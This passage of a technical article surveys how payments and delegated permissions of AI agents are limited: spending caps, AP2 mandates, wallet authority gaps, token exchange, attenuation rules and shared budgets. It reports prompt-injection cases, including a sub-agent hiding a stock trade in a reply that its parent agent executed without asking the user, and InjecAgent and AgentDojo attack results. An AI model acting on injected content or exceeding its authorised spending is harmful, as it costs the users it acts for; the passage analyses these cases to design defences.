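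The two checks stop only actions that break a written limit, such as using a tool that isn't permitted or making a loop of payments that exceeds the cap. An agent can still do harm within both limits, because a list of permitted tools and a total in dollars describe only a small part of what the user wants.

### What a cap is meant to do

Defenders of spending caps reply that a cap is meant to limit the loss, not to make sure each purchase is right. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* argues that fixed limits keep the worst-case effects "strictly bounded" even when an attacker manipulates the agent. By that standard, a $10 cap has worked even if the agent spends all of it on useless data, because the user has lost no more than $10.

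A spending cap limits the purchase price, but the price is often only part of the loss. *RAILS*, by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), describes an agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. A cap limits the fare but not the cost of missing the trip. In another example, an agent drafts a supply contract that gives up an indemnity, and the company is bound by it before anyone notices. No cap would have prevented this, because signing cost nothing.

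### The wrong item or the wrong payee

An access policy may let an agent buy flights, and the spending cap may cover the fare, but the agent can still book the wrong week because neither limit specifies which week the user meant. This can happen even when the seller is honest and delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

The simplest remedy is a list of approved payees, like the one in AWS's payment package. It blocks payments to anyone else, but the agent can still buy the wrong item from an approved shop. It also works poorly for marketplaces, where one approved name may cover thousands of sellers. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signed record of such a purchase identifies only the marketplace, even if one of its sellers set the terms and fees.

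AP2, which Google published in 2025, goes further with mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the items and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

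If the user is present, they approve the finished basket. If not, they sign open mandates in advance, which set limits on what the agent may buy. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular basket, and the merchant and payment companies check these against the limits:

| Limit in an open mandate | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants and payees | Who sells the goods and who gets the money | The wrong item from an approved shop |
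| Line items | Product IDs and quantities | A listed product that doesn't suit the user |
| Amount range | The size of one payment | A poor price within the range |
| Budget and recurrence | The total and number of repeat payments | Repeat purchases that nobody needs |
| Execution date | When the payment may happen | A bad purchase on the right day |

In AP2's sample data, a mandate lets an agent buy one pair of a particular gold sneaker in a women's size 9 from one shop for up to $200, and it expires after an hour. The agent finds the pair for $199. A size 8 would fail the check because the product ID includes the size.

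A user who asks for "comfortable running shoes" has no product ID to sign, so the agent has to draw up the list of acceptable products itself. The mandate is only as reliable as that list. When a request doesn't name a specific product, AP2 lets the merchant ask the user to come back and confirm the purchase, but this helps only if the merchant will risk losing the sale.

The merchant also checks the items against the checkout mandate, but it has an interest in the sale. The payment companies check the payee and the amount, so an independent party might not compare the basket with the user's list until a dispute begins.

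Confusion over units can cause errors here too, as it can in Cedar policies. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A developer who copied the example could set a limit of about $1 instead of about $100.

The payment industry is adopting the general idea. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, and that Mastercard contributed a similar framework. EMVCo, which sets card payment standards, is developing a way for the companies handling a payment to find out what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

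### Valid signatures on the wrong terms

In AP2, the agent drafts the terms of a mandate. A signature can prove that nobody changed those terms after signing, but they may already have been wrong when they were signed.

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 across five ways of deploying it, from a single shopping agent to a marketplace. Ten involve mandates that don't match what the user intended. The rest concern false authority (9), compromised software or directories (13), mismatched or reused transaction data (9), and inadequate records (7).

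Eight of the 48 scored "high", meaning 7.0 or above, in at least one deployment. The score averages a standard severity rating with a rating for how much the agent's autonomy makes the threat worse, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks were known only from tests. Manipulating what the agent reads before it drafts a mandate scored 7.2, while reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several. These scores are so close that a few different judgements could change the count of eight.

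Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight threats on a system they built, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. The tests show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work against a company's defences.

A general weakness is that users may approve a higher maximum than they asked for, or a mandate with no payee limit, because the accompanying explanation makes this seem normal. Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum and state when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. A fixed rule outside the model should determine when to ask the user again. The agent may learn about a fee from a seller's text, but that text should never be grounds for raising a limit. These changes are sensible, but they still depend on the user reading the screen.

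### When the wallet enforces less than the mandate

The payment system may not enforce a mandate even when its terms are right. With a card, the issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. With a stablecoin, only the token contract, the blockchain program that moves the coins, enforces anything. It checks the fields the wallet signed and has no access to the mandate.

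*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what a wallet permission allows. For example, a user might approve a mandate for one payment of ten tokens, but an allowance of ten, a common type of wallet permission, would also let the spender take two payments of five.

You and colleagues tested 12 ways of authorising a payment against nine kinds of violation, including a wrong payee, late payment and use for a different order. All 31,800 trials, run on local copies of contract code, matched their predictions. The 300 trials of each combination always gave the same result, so they describe the evidence as 106 separate checks.

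The study also sampled 26,653 stablecoin authorisations used on the Base network between May and November 2026. In 98.7% of cases, anyone who held the signature could have redeemed the authorisation. The risk is smaller than this suggests because the usual x402 signature fixes the payee and the amount, so the holder can't redirect the money. They can still interfere with the timing of the payment or with which order it counts for. The median payment was about half a cent. The study measured exposure, not misuse.

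MandateLock, the remedy from You et al., puts a fingerprint of the mandate's terms into the signature and sends the payment through a small contract that checks them. It rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. Processing a payment costs $0.00090 (16% of the median payment), compared with $0.00072 (13%) for an ordinary x402 payment.

MandateLock makes the wallet's approval screen harder to check. When the researchers tried it with MetaMask, a popular wallet, the screen showed the contract's address instead of the merchant's. MandateLock also covers only single payments of a fixed amount, so it doesn't work for "upto" prices or subscriptions.

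### Free actions that do damage

Emailing a customer's file to the wrong person costs nothing, so a spending cap won't stop it. The access policy permits the email because the agent needs to send email to do its job. The policy can restrict which addresses the agent emails, but it can't ensure that each attachment goes to the right customer.

Human approval can help, but if it is required only above a dollar threshold, it will never apply to a free action. The operator therefore has to list the kinds of action that need approval whatever they cost, such as sending files outside the company, deleting records or signing contracts. The list will probably miss some harmful actions. An agent can also disclose a secret by typing it into a search engine, and few companies would want to approve every search.

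Payments themselves disclose information. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that public transaction records show whom an agent deals with and when, and that others may infer its strategy from this. If an investment firm's agent suddenly buys a lot of data about one company, a competitor could guess the firm's plans before the firm makes a trade.

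AP2 limits disclosure by having the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate needed for a purchase. The user's maximum price is in the payment mandate, which doesn't normally go to the merchant. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could learn that maximum.

Hiding more of the record also has a cost. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it leaves less evidence for working out what went wrong.

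### Small purchases that add up

Suppose an access policy lets an agent buy software for a team, and the agent has a $100 spending cap. It signs up for 20 trial subscriptions at $1 each, and each renews at $30 a month. Every purchase passes both checks because the policy permits it and the initial charges total only $20. But the company now owes $600 a month, a total nobody approved, until someone cancels the subscriptions.

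Zhang and colleagues consider this the main weakness of authorisation. They divide an agent's payment into discovery of the seller and its terms, authorisation, execution and accounting. They conclude that authorisation acts as "a local validity filter over individual transactions". It can check that each payment meets the rules, but not whether the agent's behaviour over time still matches what the user agreed to. Users consent at the start, and later payments rely on that consent even if circumstances have changed.

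The survey overstates the point when it says that authorisation policies don't capture cumulative spending, because it also describes wallets that enforce cumulative limits, and an AgentCore payment session enforces them too. Its argument about purpose is stronger, because a running total can stop an agent at $100 but can't show that the agent has bought five tools that do the same job.

A common remedy is to require human approval above a certain amount. In AP2, if a merchant or payment company can't confirm that a purchase meets the mandate's limits, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the absent user back to approve or reject the actual basket.

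A per-call limit doesn't cap total spending. With a $50 approval threshold, an agent could make 40 purchases of $45, or $1,800 in total, without asking anyone. If it had to ask each time its total passed another $500, a person would get three requests and could review the purchases together. Approving spending at intervals is less tiring than approving every payment, although the agent may have to wait overnight for an answer.

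AP2 also recommends keeping open mandates as short-lived as practical, notifying users of purchases, and letting them manage active mandates. These measures would make a subscription easier to notice, but they wouldn't cancel it.

AP2's protection against using one open mandate for two purchases at once is weaker. The agent's software must avoid doing this, but payment companies can choose whether to reject the second purchase. A company that relies on these limits should find out whether its payment provider rejects it.

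### Paying for something that never arrives

Neither check covers what the seller delivers after payment. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in the systems they surveyed. A blockchain can prove that the money moved but not that the service was satisfactory.

Paying in advance protects the seller but puts the buyer at risk. A second survey, *SoK* (2026), covers the wider economic infrastructure for agents. It tested several arrangements and found that a buyer who paid in advance could be left without the service, even after retrying the request.

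Sellers can lose out too. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, examined x402, which had carried about 130 million transactions by May 2026. They set out five guarantees that a sound system should give:

- the payment reaches the merchant
- it covers the price
- it applies to one particular resource
- it works only once
- the seller does no costly work until the money is secure

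The researchers found four classes of flaw that broke these guarantees in official software kits and a live deployment. In the worst cases, sellers' resources leaked at a rate of 100%. Some flaws came from the x402 specification itself, so careful programming alone wouldn't remove them. The researchers reported all their findings to the vendors and proposed fixes.

Escrow is the usual way to tie payment to delivery. A third party or a contract holds the money until the seller has done the work. *TessPay* (2026) releases the money after receiving cryptographic evidence that the task ran. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) is designed for purchases with delayed delivery and refunds, and uses the seller's booking or order system to determine whether delivery took place. An optional arbiter can settle challenges. Relying on the seller's system is practical for a hotel booking, but it gives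 the seller a lot of control over the evidence.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue that escrow always needs someone or something to decide whether the work meets the agreement. A language model could judge, but it may favour longer answers or fall for misleading ones. In *SoK*'s tests of an escrow design that let whoever controlled a designated address decide, the system paid for all 12 submissions that didn't meet the requirements and only 8 of the 16 that did. These were constructed test cases, so they don't show how often real evaluators fail. With an objective test that the provider could trigger itself, the system paid for all 64 correct outputs and rejected the substituted ones.

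Escrow is most useful when a program can check the result, such as a calculation or a file in a fixed format. It is less useful for work like a market report, because whether the report is insightful is a matter of opinion.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose a clearing system for the harder cases. The parties first turn the request into a signed, structured agreement, which sets a minimum standard of evidence. Several kinds of verifier then assess the work, and no significant payment may be made on evidence below that standard. This would make decisions easier to audit, but good evidence can still lead to a wrong verdict, and the agreement may misstate what the user wanted. The proposal comes from a company that wants to provide the service.

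None of this makes much sense for a payment of half a cent. You et al. found that even an immediate payment through Coinbase's escrow contracts costs $0.00138, about a quarter of the median payment they measured. For purchases this small, an agent would do better to buy a little first and stop using sellers whose data is bad.

### A budget used up on purpose

A spending cap can also cause harm when it works as intended. If an attacker gets an agent to waste its budget on permitted purchases, the cap will block the purchases it needs later. If a session is capped at $10 and each market data purchase costs $4, two useless purchases block a third. The attacker doesn't have to receive any of the money. The direct loss is $8, but a trading firm might lose far more if its agent can't buy prices the next morning.

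Reservations add to this risk because an "upto" purchase can tie up its full maximum. Per-payment and per-seller maximums make the budget run out more slowly, and an alert at half the budget gives someone time to react.

Customers can also make an agent that sells services use up its own budget for model costs. A reasoning model may do a lot of hidden work to produce a short answer. Ling and colleagues prove that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest customers and limit the seller's exposure to this manipulation. Their combined defence cut the reasoning cost per call by 47%, with 2.8% overhead. It also cut the attacker's leverage from 8.7 to 0.9, which presumably makes the attack unprofitable.

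Raising a buyer's cap makes the budget harder to exhaust but lets an attacker waste more money. Reserving part of the existing budget for essential purchases is usually better. In AgentCore, a payment session can't restrict what the agent buys, so this requires a second session and application code that uses it only for essential purchases. Some of the reserved money may go unused.

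## Passing permissions from one agent to another

In the examples so far, a single agent has made every tool call. In many systems, however, a coordinator agent splits a task into parts and gives them to worker agents. A worker that has to pay an invoice needs permission to do so, and it normally gets that permission by delegation, in which a principal passes some of its authority to another agent.

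### What goes wrong when a worker inherits everything

The easiest way to give a worker permission is to hand it the coordinator's login token. A worker that only has to read ten web pages can then also pay invoices, and if one of those pages contains injected instructions, the attacker can do everything the coordinator can. *Delegation as Data* (2026), which describes how to use Cedar to restrict the sub-agents of the AI agent OpenClaw, warns that dividing a task this way multiplies the risk, because every new worker can misuse its parent's full authority.

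People take the same shortcut when a system makes delegation difficult. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Alice lets Bob read a file, and Bob wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the permissions. If she is away, Bob may give Carol his password, and Carol can then open everything else Bob can open.

A sub-agent can also do harm through its parent's authority. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* describes a vulnerability from November 2025 in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade in a routine reply, and the parent agent made the trade without asking the user. Taking trading permission away from the sub-agent wouldn't have prevented this, because the parent used its own permission. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The parent shouldn't have had permission to trade unless its task required it.

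### Keeping only the overlap

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may become narrower but never wider. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes it as a formula:

**S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)**

Here S(pᵢ) is the scope of the agent at step i, meaning everything it may do. S(pᵢ₋₁) is its parent's scope, S_role(pᵢ) is the scope of its own role, and ⊓ means the overlap of those last two scopes. An agent may therefore do something only if its parent may do it and its own role includes it.

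A scope lists resources, types of action, classes of data and forbidden combinations of actions. The overlap of two scopes keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes list, but it keeps every forbidden combination from either one, because more bans mean less authority.

Suppose a user in an accounts department asks a coordinator to deal with some invoices, and the coordinator passes the payments to a worker:

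| Step | What the role allows by itself | What the principal may do in this task |
|---|---|---|
| User | Read invoices, edit supplier details, pay invoices | Read invoices, edit supplier details, pay invoices |
| Coordinator | Read invoices, edit supplier details, pay invoices, send email | Read invoices, edit supplier details, pay invoices, but not edit and pay in one session |
| Worker | Read invoices, pay invoices, send email | Read invoices, pay invoices, with the same ban |

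Both agents' roles include email, but neither agent may send any because the user isn't allowed to. The worker also inherits a ban in the coordinator's role on editing and paying in the same session. If the coordinator changes a supplier's bank details, the worker can't pay an invoice later in that session. This makes it harder for an attacker to redirect a payment by changing the account number first.

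Attenuation stops a scope from growing but doesn't guarantee that it shrinks. If the worker's role is as broad as the coordinator's scope, the worker gets all of it. In *Delegation as Data*, the main agent chooses each sub-agent's scope, guided by its prompt, and the system checks only that the agent doesn't grant more than it has. A coordinator under an attacker's influence could therefore delegate its entire scope. Muruaga's formula is safer in this respect if an operator writes the role scopes in advance.

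The OpenClaw demonstration stores each delegation as a record of the permitted actions, any limits on files or commands, and an expiry time. When the sub-agent makes a call, a checkpoint outside the agent looks up the record. It refuses the call if the record has expired or doesn't include the action, and otherwise adds the record's contents to the Cedar request. The Cedar policies stay the same, so nobody has to write a new one for a sub-agent that may exist for only a few minutes.

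The overlap can also be too narrow for legitimate work. For example, a manager may be allowed to see the average salary in a department but not each person's pay. A worker agent can't calculate the average under the manager's authority, because that would mean reading the individual salaries. One solution is a tool that has its own access to the salaries and returns only the average.

### Exchanging tokens at a server

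A login token can carry the narrowed authority from one agent to the next. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard from the IETF, lets a program trade one token for another at a server. In a delegation, the new token can name both the agent and the person whose rights the agent is using.

Security Boulevard's *I Gave 4 AI Agents a Corporate Bank Account* (2026) describes a demonstration that Strata Identity, an identity software company, built with four finance agents. The clerk agent can't pay anything. The manager agent can pay invoices of up to $50,000, the director agent up to $250,000, and the CFO agent up to $500,000. The agents can reach the finance system only through a gateway, which checks each call against a Rego policy.

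When a person logs in, the server gives each agent a token that contains the person's name and role, along with the agent's name and role. The CFO agent then gets different results for different people:

| Person logged in | Payment by the CFO agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, a clerk | Any amount | Refused |
| Bob, a manager | $45,000 | Allowed |
| Bob, a manager | $75,000 | Refused |
| David, the CFO | $75,000 | Allowed |

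The company can therefore run one CFO agent for everyone without letting a clerk use it to pay invoices. But the policy isn't true attenuation, because it checks only the person's role and records the agent's role only for the audit log. If David used the manager agent, the published policy would apply his $500,000 limit, whereas the overlap rule would apply the agent's lower limit of $50,000.

The person's limit also stops applying at logout, when the agents go back to acting on their own authority. The CFO agent can pay nothing while Alice is logged in, but it can pay up to $500,000 per invoice after she logs out. A company that wants every payment to have a person's authority should refuse payments when nobody is logged in.

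These limits all apply per call, so they don't cap the total. The article's sample log also shows the manager agent paying a $75,000 invoice under Bob's login, which the printed policy would block.

In longer chains, a token can list the agents that handled a task earlier, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list is only informational and that the standard doesn't define how to validate the path. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) adds that the standard doesn't require authority to narrow at each step.

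Sweeney also describes a flaw reported to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent in the middle of a chain can present a user's token from one delegation together with an agent's token from another. The server may then sign a new token for a delegation that never took place.

Sweeney proposes that the server sign a receipt for each delegation that names both agents and both tokens. The server would also refuse any delegation that isn't strictly smaller than its parent, so a coordinator could pass on nearly all of its authority, but not all of it. The agents would never hold the user's real passwords or access tokens, because the server would make the calls for them. The proposal is one of several dozen drafts on agent identity and delegation, and none of its rules are part of the standard yet. For now, a company that uses token exchange has to write its own narrowing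 rules.

### Adding restrictions that a tool can check itself

With token exchange, an agent has to contact a server each time it delegates. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which lets an agent narrow a token's permissions itself. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block of restrictions to the end of the token. The tool that receives the token checks every block and allows only what all of them allow. If an agent alters an earlier block, the signatures no longer match.

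In Prakash's example, a person asks a coordinator to research climate policy:

1. The person's system signs a token that allows search and email, with a $5 budget, at most three levels of delegation and a 30-minute expiry time.
2. The coordinator adds a block that gives a research agent search only, with a $1 budget and a note of the reason.
3. The research agent sends the token to a search service, which checks the signatures and restrictions and returns the results.
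4. The research agent adds a final block reporting that it spent three cents.

If the research agent tried to use the token to send email, the email service would reject the request, because the coordinator's block allows only search. The report of three cents is less reliable because, by default, it is the agent's own claim. The signature proves who made the claim but not that it is true.

The search service needs the public key of the system that started the chain, but it doesn't have to query a central server about each delegation. This is useful when the coordinator and the worker belong to different companies. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, narrowing and checking the token took only 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of 2.75 seconds.

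Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to widen a scope. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. With ordinary signed tokens, 400 were rejected and 200 got through, because those tokens don't limit the levels of delegation or require a reason for each delegation. The checks are fixed rules that should give the same answer every time, so the 600 attempts are closer to six results. AIP requires only that the reason isn't blank, so a dishonest agent could write anything.

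### Two workers with $50 each

AIP's budget field sets a ceiling for each token. The tool that checks a token doesn't add up what the agent has spent, and Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

Suppose a coordinator has a $50 budget and gives each of two workers a token with a $50 ceiling. Both tokens are valid under the attenuation rule, because neither ceiling is higher than the coordinator's. But if each worker spends its full $50, the total is $100. With five workers, it would be $250.

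A coordinator can copy a permission to several workers without widening it. If it lets two workers read the invoices, they still can't read anything that the coordinator couldn't. In the formula, the overlap of a scope with itself is the same scope, whereas two $50 spending caps add up to $100. More workers can still misuse a permission faster.

Even one worker could spend more than $50, because the number on its token doesn't go down when it makes a payment. Something outside the token has to keep count, either by giving each worker a separate share of the $50 or by checking every payment against one balance.

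### The six ceilings in Bounded Agents

In Muruaga's system, the delegated authority also comes with six ceilings. Software outside the agents sets them at the start of a session and keeps count. The ceilings can fall at each delegation but never rise:

- the number of levels of delegation
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agents could do
- the number of actions that nobody can undo
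- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

None of them caps the money that agents pay to others. In one test, the system allowed two transfers and refused a third, but that limit counts actions rather than dollars, as AgentCap's budget does.

An operator scores each resource's blast radius from 0 to 1, based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each delegation. If the user starts with 1.0, the coordinator gets 0.70 and the worker 0.49. The worker could use the shared document once, which would leave 0.09, too little for a calendar entry.

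Muruaga proves that an agent under these rules can never reach more resources than its parent. What the parent has already used counts against the child, so delegating a task doesn't reset the total. But the proof compares each agent only with its parent, so by itself it doesn't limit what several workers with the same parent can do together, which was also the problem with the two $50 tokens.

### Forbidden combinations

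Two actions that are acceptable separately can also cause harm together. For example, if one agent reads a confidential document and another emails someone outside the company during the same task, the document may leak.

Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden pairs of actions and a record of what the agents have done in the session. It refuses any action that would complete a pair. Longer sequences can go on a separate list, which helps if an agent copies a document into a harmless-looking file before sending it.

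The composition result is that if the list of forbidden pairs of actions is complete, no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. To prove this, suppose an outcome needs both actions in a forbidden pair. When an agent attempts the second action, the first is already on record, so the system refuses.

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The list includes at least one necessary pair for every outcome that the company wants to prevent.
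- The system checks actions one at a time, even when several agents are working at once.
- The list doesn't change during the session.

The list's completeness is the hardest to guarantee, because someone has to think of every harmful outcome in advance. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in the InjecAgent tests rose from 0% to 39.9%.

Muruaga tested the system on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the two sets of attacks also used to test AgentCap. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Neither test depended on whether an attacker could fool the model.

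| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, data theft | 75% to 100%, depending on the kind of task | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction of data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation of data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system did best against data theft, which usually needs two steps. It did much worse against direct harm, because one permitted action can be enough to cause it. For example, the system doesn't check whether a permitted payment is going to the right recipient.

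Eighteen of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded despite the system. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files after reading data, and the list did not include that pair of actions.

The restrictions also blocked some legitimate work. The task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions outright. On banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approvals and to 50.0% without them.

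The evidence on delegation itself is weaker. Muruaga ran 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. But Muruaga wrote both the software and the scenarios, so the results mainly show that the code follows the model. The system also has a known gap, because an agent can read a document in one session and send it in another.

### How long it takes to withdraw a permission

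Suppose a user notices that a worker is misbehaving and withdraws the coordinator's permission. The worker may already have its own token, which would let it keep working until the token expires or is rejected.

At first, logging out of the finance demonstration changed the user's screen, but the agents kept their old tokens, so all four could still act with David's $500,000 limit after he logged out. The developer fixed this by making logout replace all four agents' tokens at once. Each agent takes about three seconds to reconnect with its new token. The gateway also creates a separate token for each tool call. These tokens last only five seconds, so a stolen one is of little use.

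AIP relies on tokens expiring to end an agent's access. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour, and a worker's token can't outlast its parent's. An organisation can publish a list of revoked tokens, but neither version of the AIP software checks it. In the climate research example, a misbehaving agent could therefore continue for up to 30 minutes.

Sweeney's proposal is much faster. The server would have to cancel a token within one second and every token derived from it within five. These times are draft requirements, not measurements. The server could do this because every call goes through it, but no agent could work while it was down. As a backstop, tokens would normally last 15 minutes and never more than an hour.

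The server can cancel all the derived tokens only if it has a record of which ones came from the coordinator. Ordinary logs may show every call but not whose permission it used. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that every delegation carry a record of its parent, so that an operator can trace an action back to the person who started the task. They haven't tested the proposal.

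The delay matters most when an agent is spending money. A worker that buys $4 of market data every ten seconds can make 180 purchases worth $720 in 30 minutes. If the server stopped it within five seconds, it could make at most one more purchase. A $10 spending cap would stop it after two purchases even if nobody withdrew its permission, provided all the workers' payments counted against the same cap.

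## Dividing a budget among agents that run at once

Tracking spending is hardest when several agents run at once, because two of them can check the same balance before either has spent from it.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system that did not track its agents' spending. Two of the four agents got into a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

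### How a shared balance fails

Budget conservation is the rule that the budgets a coordinator hands out, plus what it has spent or reserved itself, never exceed the amount it first received:

**budgets handed out + spent + reserved ≤ amount first granted**

Suppose a coordinator receives $50. It gives two workers $20 each, spends $3 and reserves $2 for a payment in progress. These amounts total $45, so the coordinator can hand out at most $5 more. If each worker applies the same rule to its own $20, the whole team can't spend more than $50, however many levels of workers there are. Giving each of the two workers a $50 token would break this rule from the start.

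A team of agents can also overspend without allocating more than its budget, if the agents share one balance and check it at the same time. Khan reproduced this fault with three agents and a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The program compared the balance with an estimated cost before each model call and recorded the actual cost afterwards. All three agents checked the balance before any cost was recorded, so each found the full 60 units. Each call cost 23 units, for a total of 69.

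The agents went over the cap in all 30 runs. The same program stayed within caps of 69 and 100, because three calls at 23 units each cost 69. A developer who tested it with a generous cap would therefore miss the problem.

### One counter or separate budgets

There are two ways to repair this program. One is to keep the shared balance and add a lock, which makes the other agents wait while one of them checks the balance and reserves money. The other is to split the cap into a separate budget for each agent before any of them starts. Khan tested both, with a reservation of 31 units for each call:

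| Arrangement | Cap | Runs over the cap | Agents that ran | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Separate budgets | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Separate budgets | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

With the lock, one agent reserved 31 of the 60 units. That left 29, too little for another reservation, so the program refused the other two agents. If they had waited for the first call to finish, its actual cost of 23 would have left 37 units, enough for one more reservation. With separate budgets, each agent had 20 units and needed 31, so none could start, although 60 units would have paid for two calls. As before, each set of 30 runs is closer to a single result than to 30 separate ones.

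A shared counter lets agents use more of the budget because any agent can spend any of it. Suppose one agent needs $35 and another needs $10. Both can finish if they share $50. If each has its own $25 instead, the first runs out before it finishes and the second leaves $15 unspent.

Every payment has to go through the shared counter, so an agent that loses its connection to it must stop, however much money is left. A fast agent can also use up money that a slower one needs. In another test, Khan ran four agents on one five-cent balance in Rig, a framework for building agents. They spent four cents, within the cap, but one agent made 11 calls while another made only two.

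Worker agents with separate budgets can keep paying when the coordinator is unreachable, and none can spend another's share. But separate budgets make it harder to use the money well, especially when the number of workers needed is uncertain. If the coordinator splits $50 equally among ten planned workers and only two start, $40 goes unused.

### Child budgets that fit within the parent's

Ye and Tan's proposed Agent Contracts framework gives agents separate budgets and moves unused amounts between them. A contract sets out an agent's task, tools, deadline, budgets and conditions for success. A coordinator can issue smaller contracts to its workers, but their budgets can't total more than its own. This limit applies separately to each resource, such as tokens, web searches or dollars.

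The coordinator can divide the budget equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the workers request. Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. With a $50 budget and a 10% reserve, the coordinator has $45 to divide. If it expects one task to be twice as hard as the other, it gives the workers $30 and $15. If the first worker finishes after spending $18, the coordinator can add the remaining $12 to the $5 reserve and give the $17 to whichever worker needs it.

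Ye and Tan tested this on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent gathered material, another analysed it and a third wrote the report, all sharing a budget of 100,000 tokens. As expected, the coordinator never allocated more than the budget, because the software checked the total each time it issued a contract.

In the test, one agent used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the software stopped it. Like other caps checked after each call, this one can block the next call but not the one that goes over. A 15% reserve on 100,000 tokens would be 15,000 tokens, slightly less than that agent's excess of 16,000. The conservation rule therefore limits how much the coordinator allocates, but the agents can still spend more. The three agents also worked one after another, so the test doesn't show what happens when they spend at the same time.

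In a separate test on 70 programming problems, a pair of agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens than a pair without them. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The token budget probably caused little of the saving, because the reported spread of the results is too narrow for any of the limited runs to have reached its budget of 50,000 tokens. The agents with limits also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included how much they had left.

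### A budget that a program can't copy

An ordinary program stores a budget as a number, and any part of the program can copy a number. If a developer passes the number 50 to two workers by mistake, each of them has $50. Khan's software makes this mistake impossible to write. It represents a budget as an object in Rust, a programming language whose compiler keeps track of which part of a program owns each value. (The compiler turns the written code into software that can run.)

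The budget object has no copy operation. A program can do three main things with it, each of which uses up the original:

- spend part of it and get back an object with the remainder
- split it into two objects that add up to the original
- merge two objects into one

If the program tries to use the original again after any of these, the compiler rejects the code. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty three-agent program. One gave two agents the same budget, one copied the budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it. None compiled. If a program loses a budget object, the money goes unspent, so the cap still holds.

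Khan compared the object with a locked Python counter and with Agent Contracts at a cap of two cents, and none of them went over. The object's cap is no stronger than that of a shared counter with a lock, but it doesn't depend on developers remembering to use the lock, which they do sometimes forget.

Still, the compiler checks only who holds the budget. The cap depends on ordinary arithmetic and a good estimate of each call's cost. Khan also hasn't proved that the compiled program keeps every property of the source code, although no test showed a failure. A more practical limit is that Python has no equivalent check, and roughly 70 to 80 percent of the overruns in Khan's catalogue came from Python projects.

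The guarantee also holds only within a single program. Once a coordinator sends part of its budget to a worker on another machine, the compiler can't check how that machine uses it, and messages between the two can get lost.

### Three payments from a budget of two

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how a team can overspend after dividing its budget correctly. A user allows two paid actions, and the coordinator gives one to worker A and one to worker B:

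| Step | What happens | Actions the coordinator counts as left | Payments that take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B makes its payment | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A sends a payment request, but no reply arrives | 1, held for A | 1 |
| 3 | The coordinator stops waiting, assumes A has failed and takes back A's unit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The coordinator gives the unit to B, which spends it | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 |

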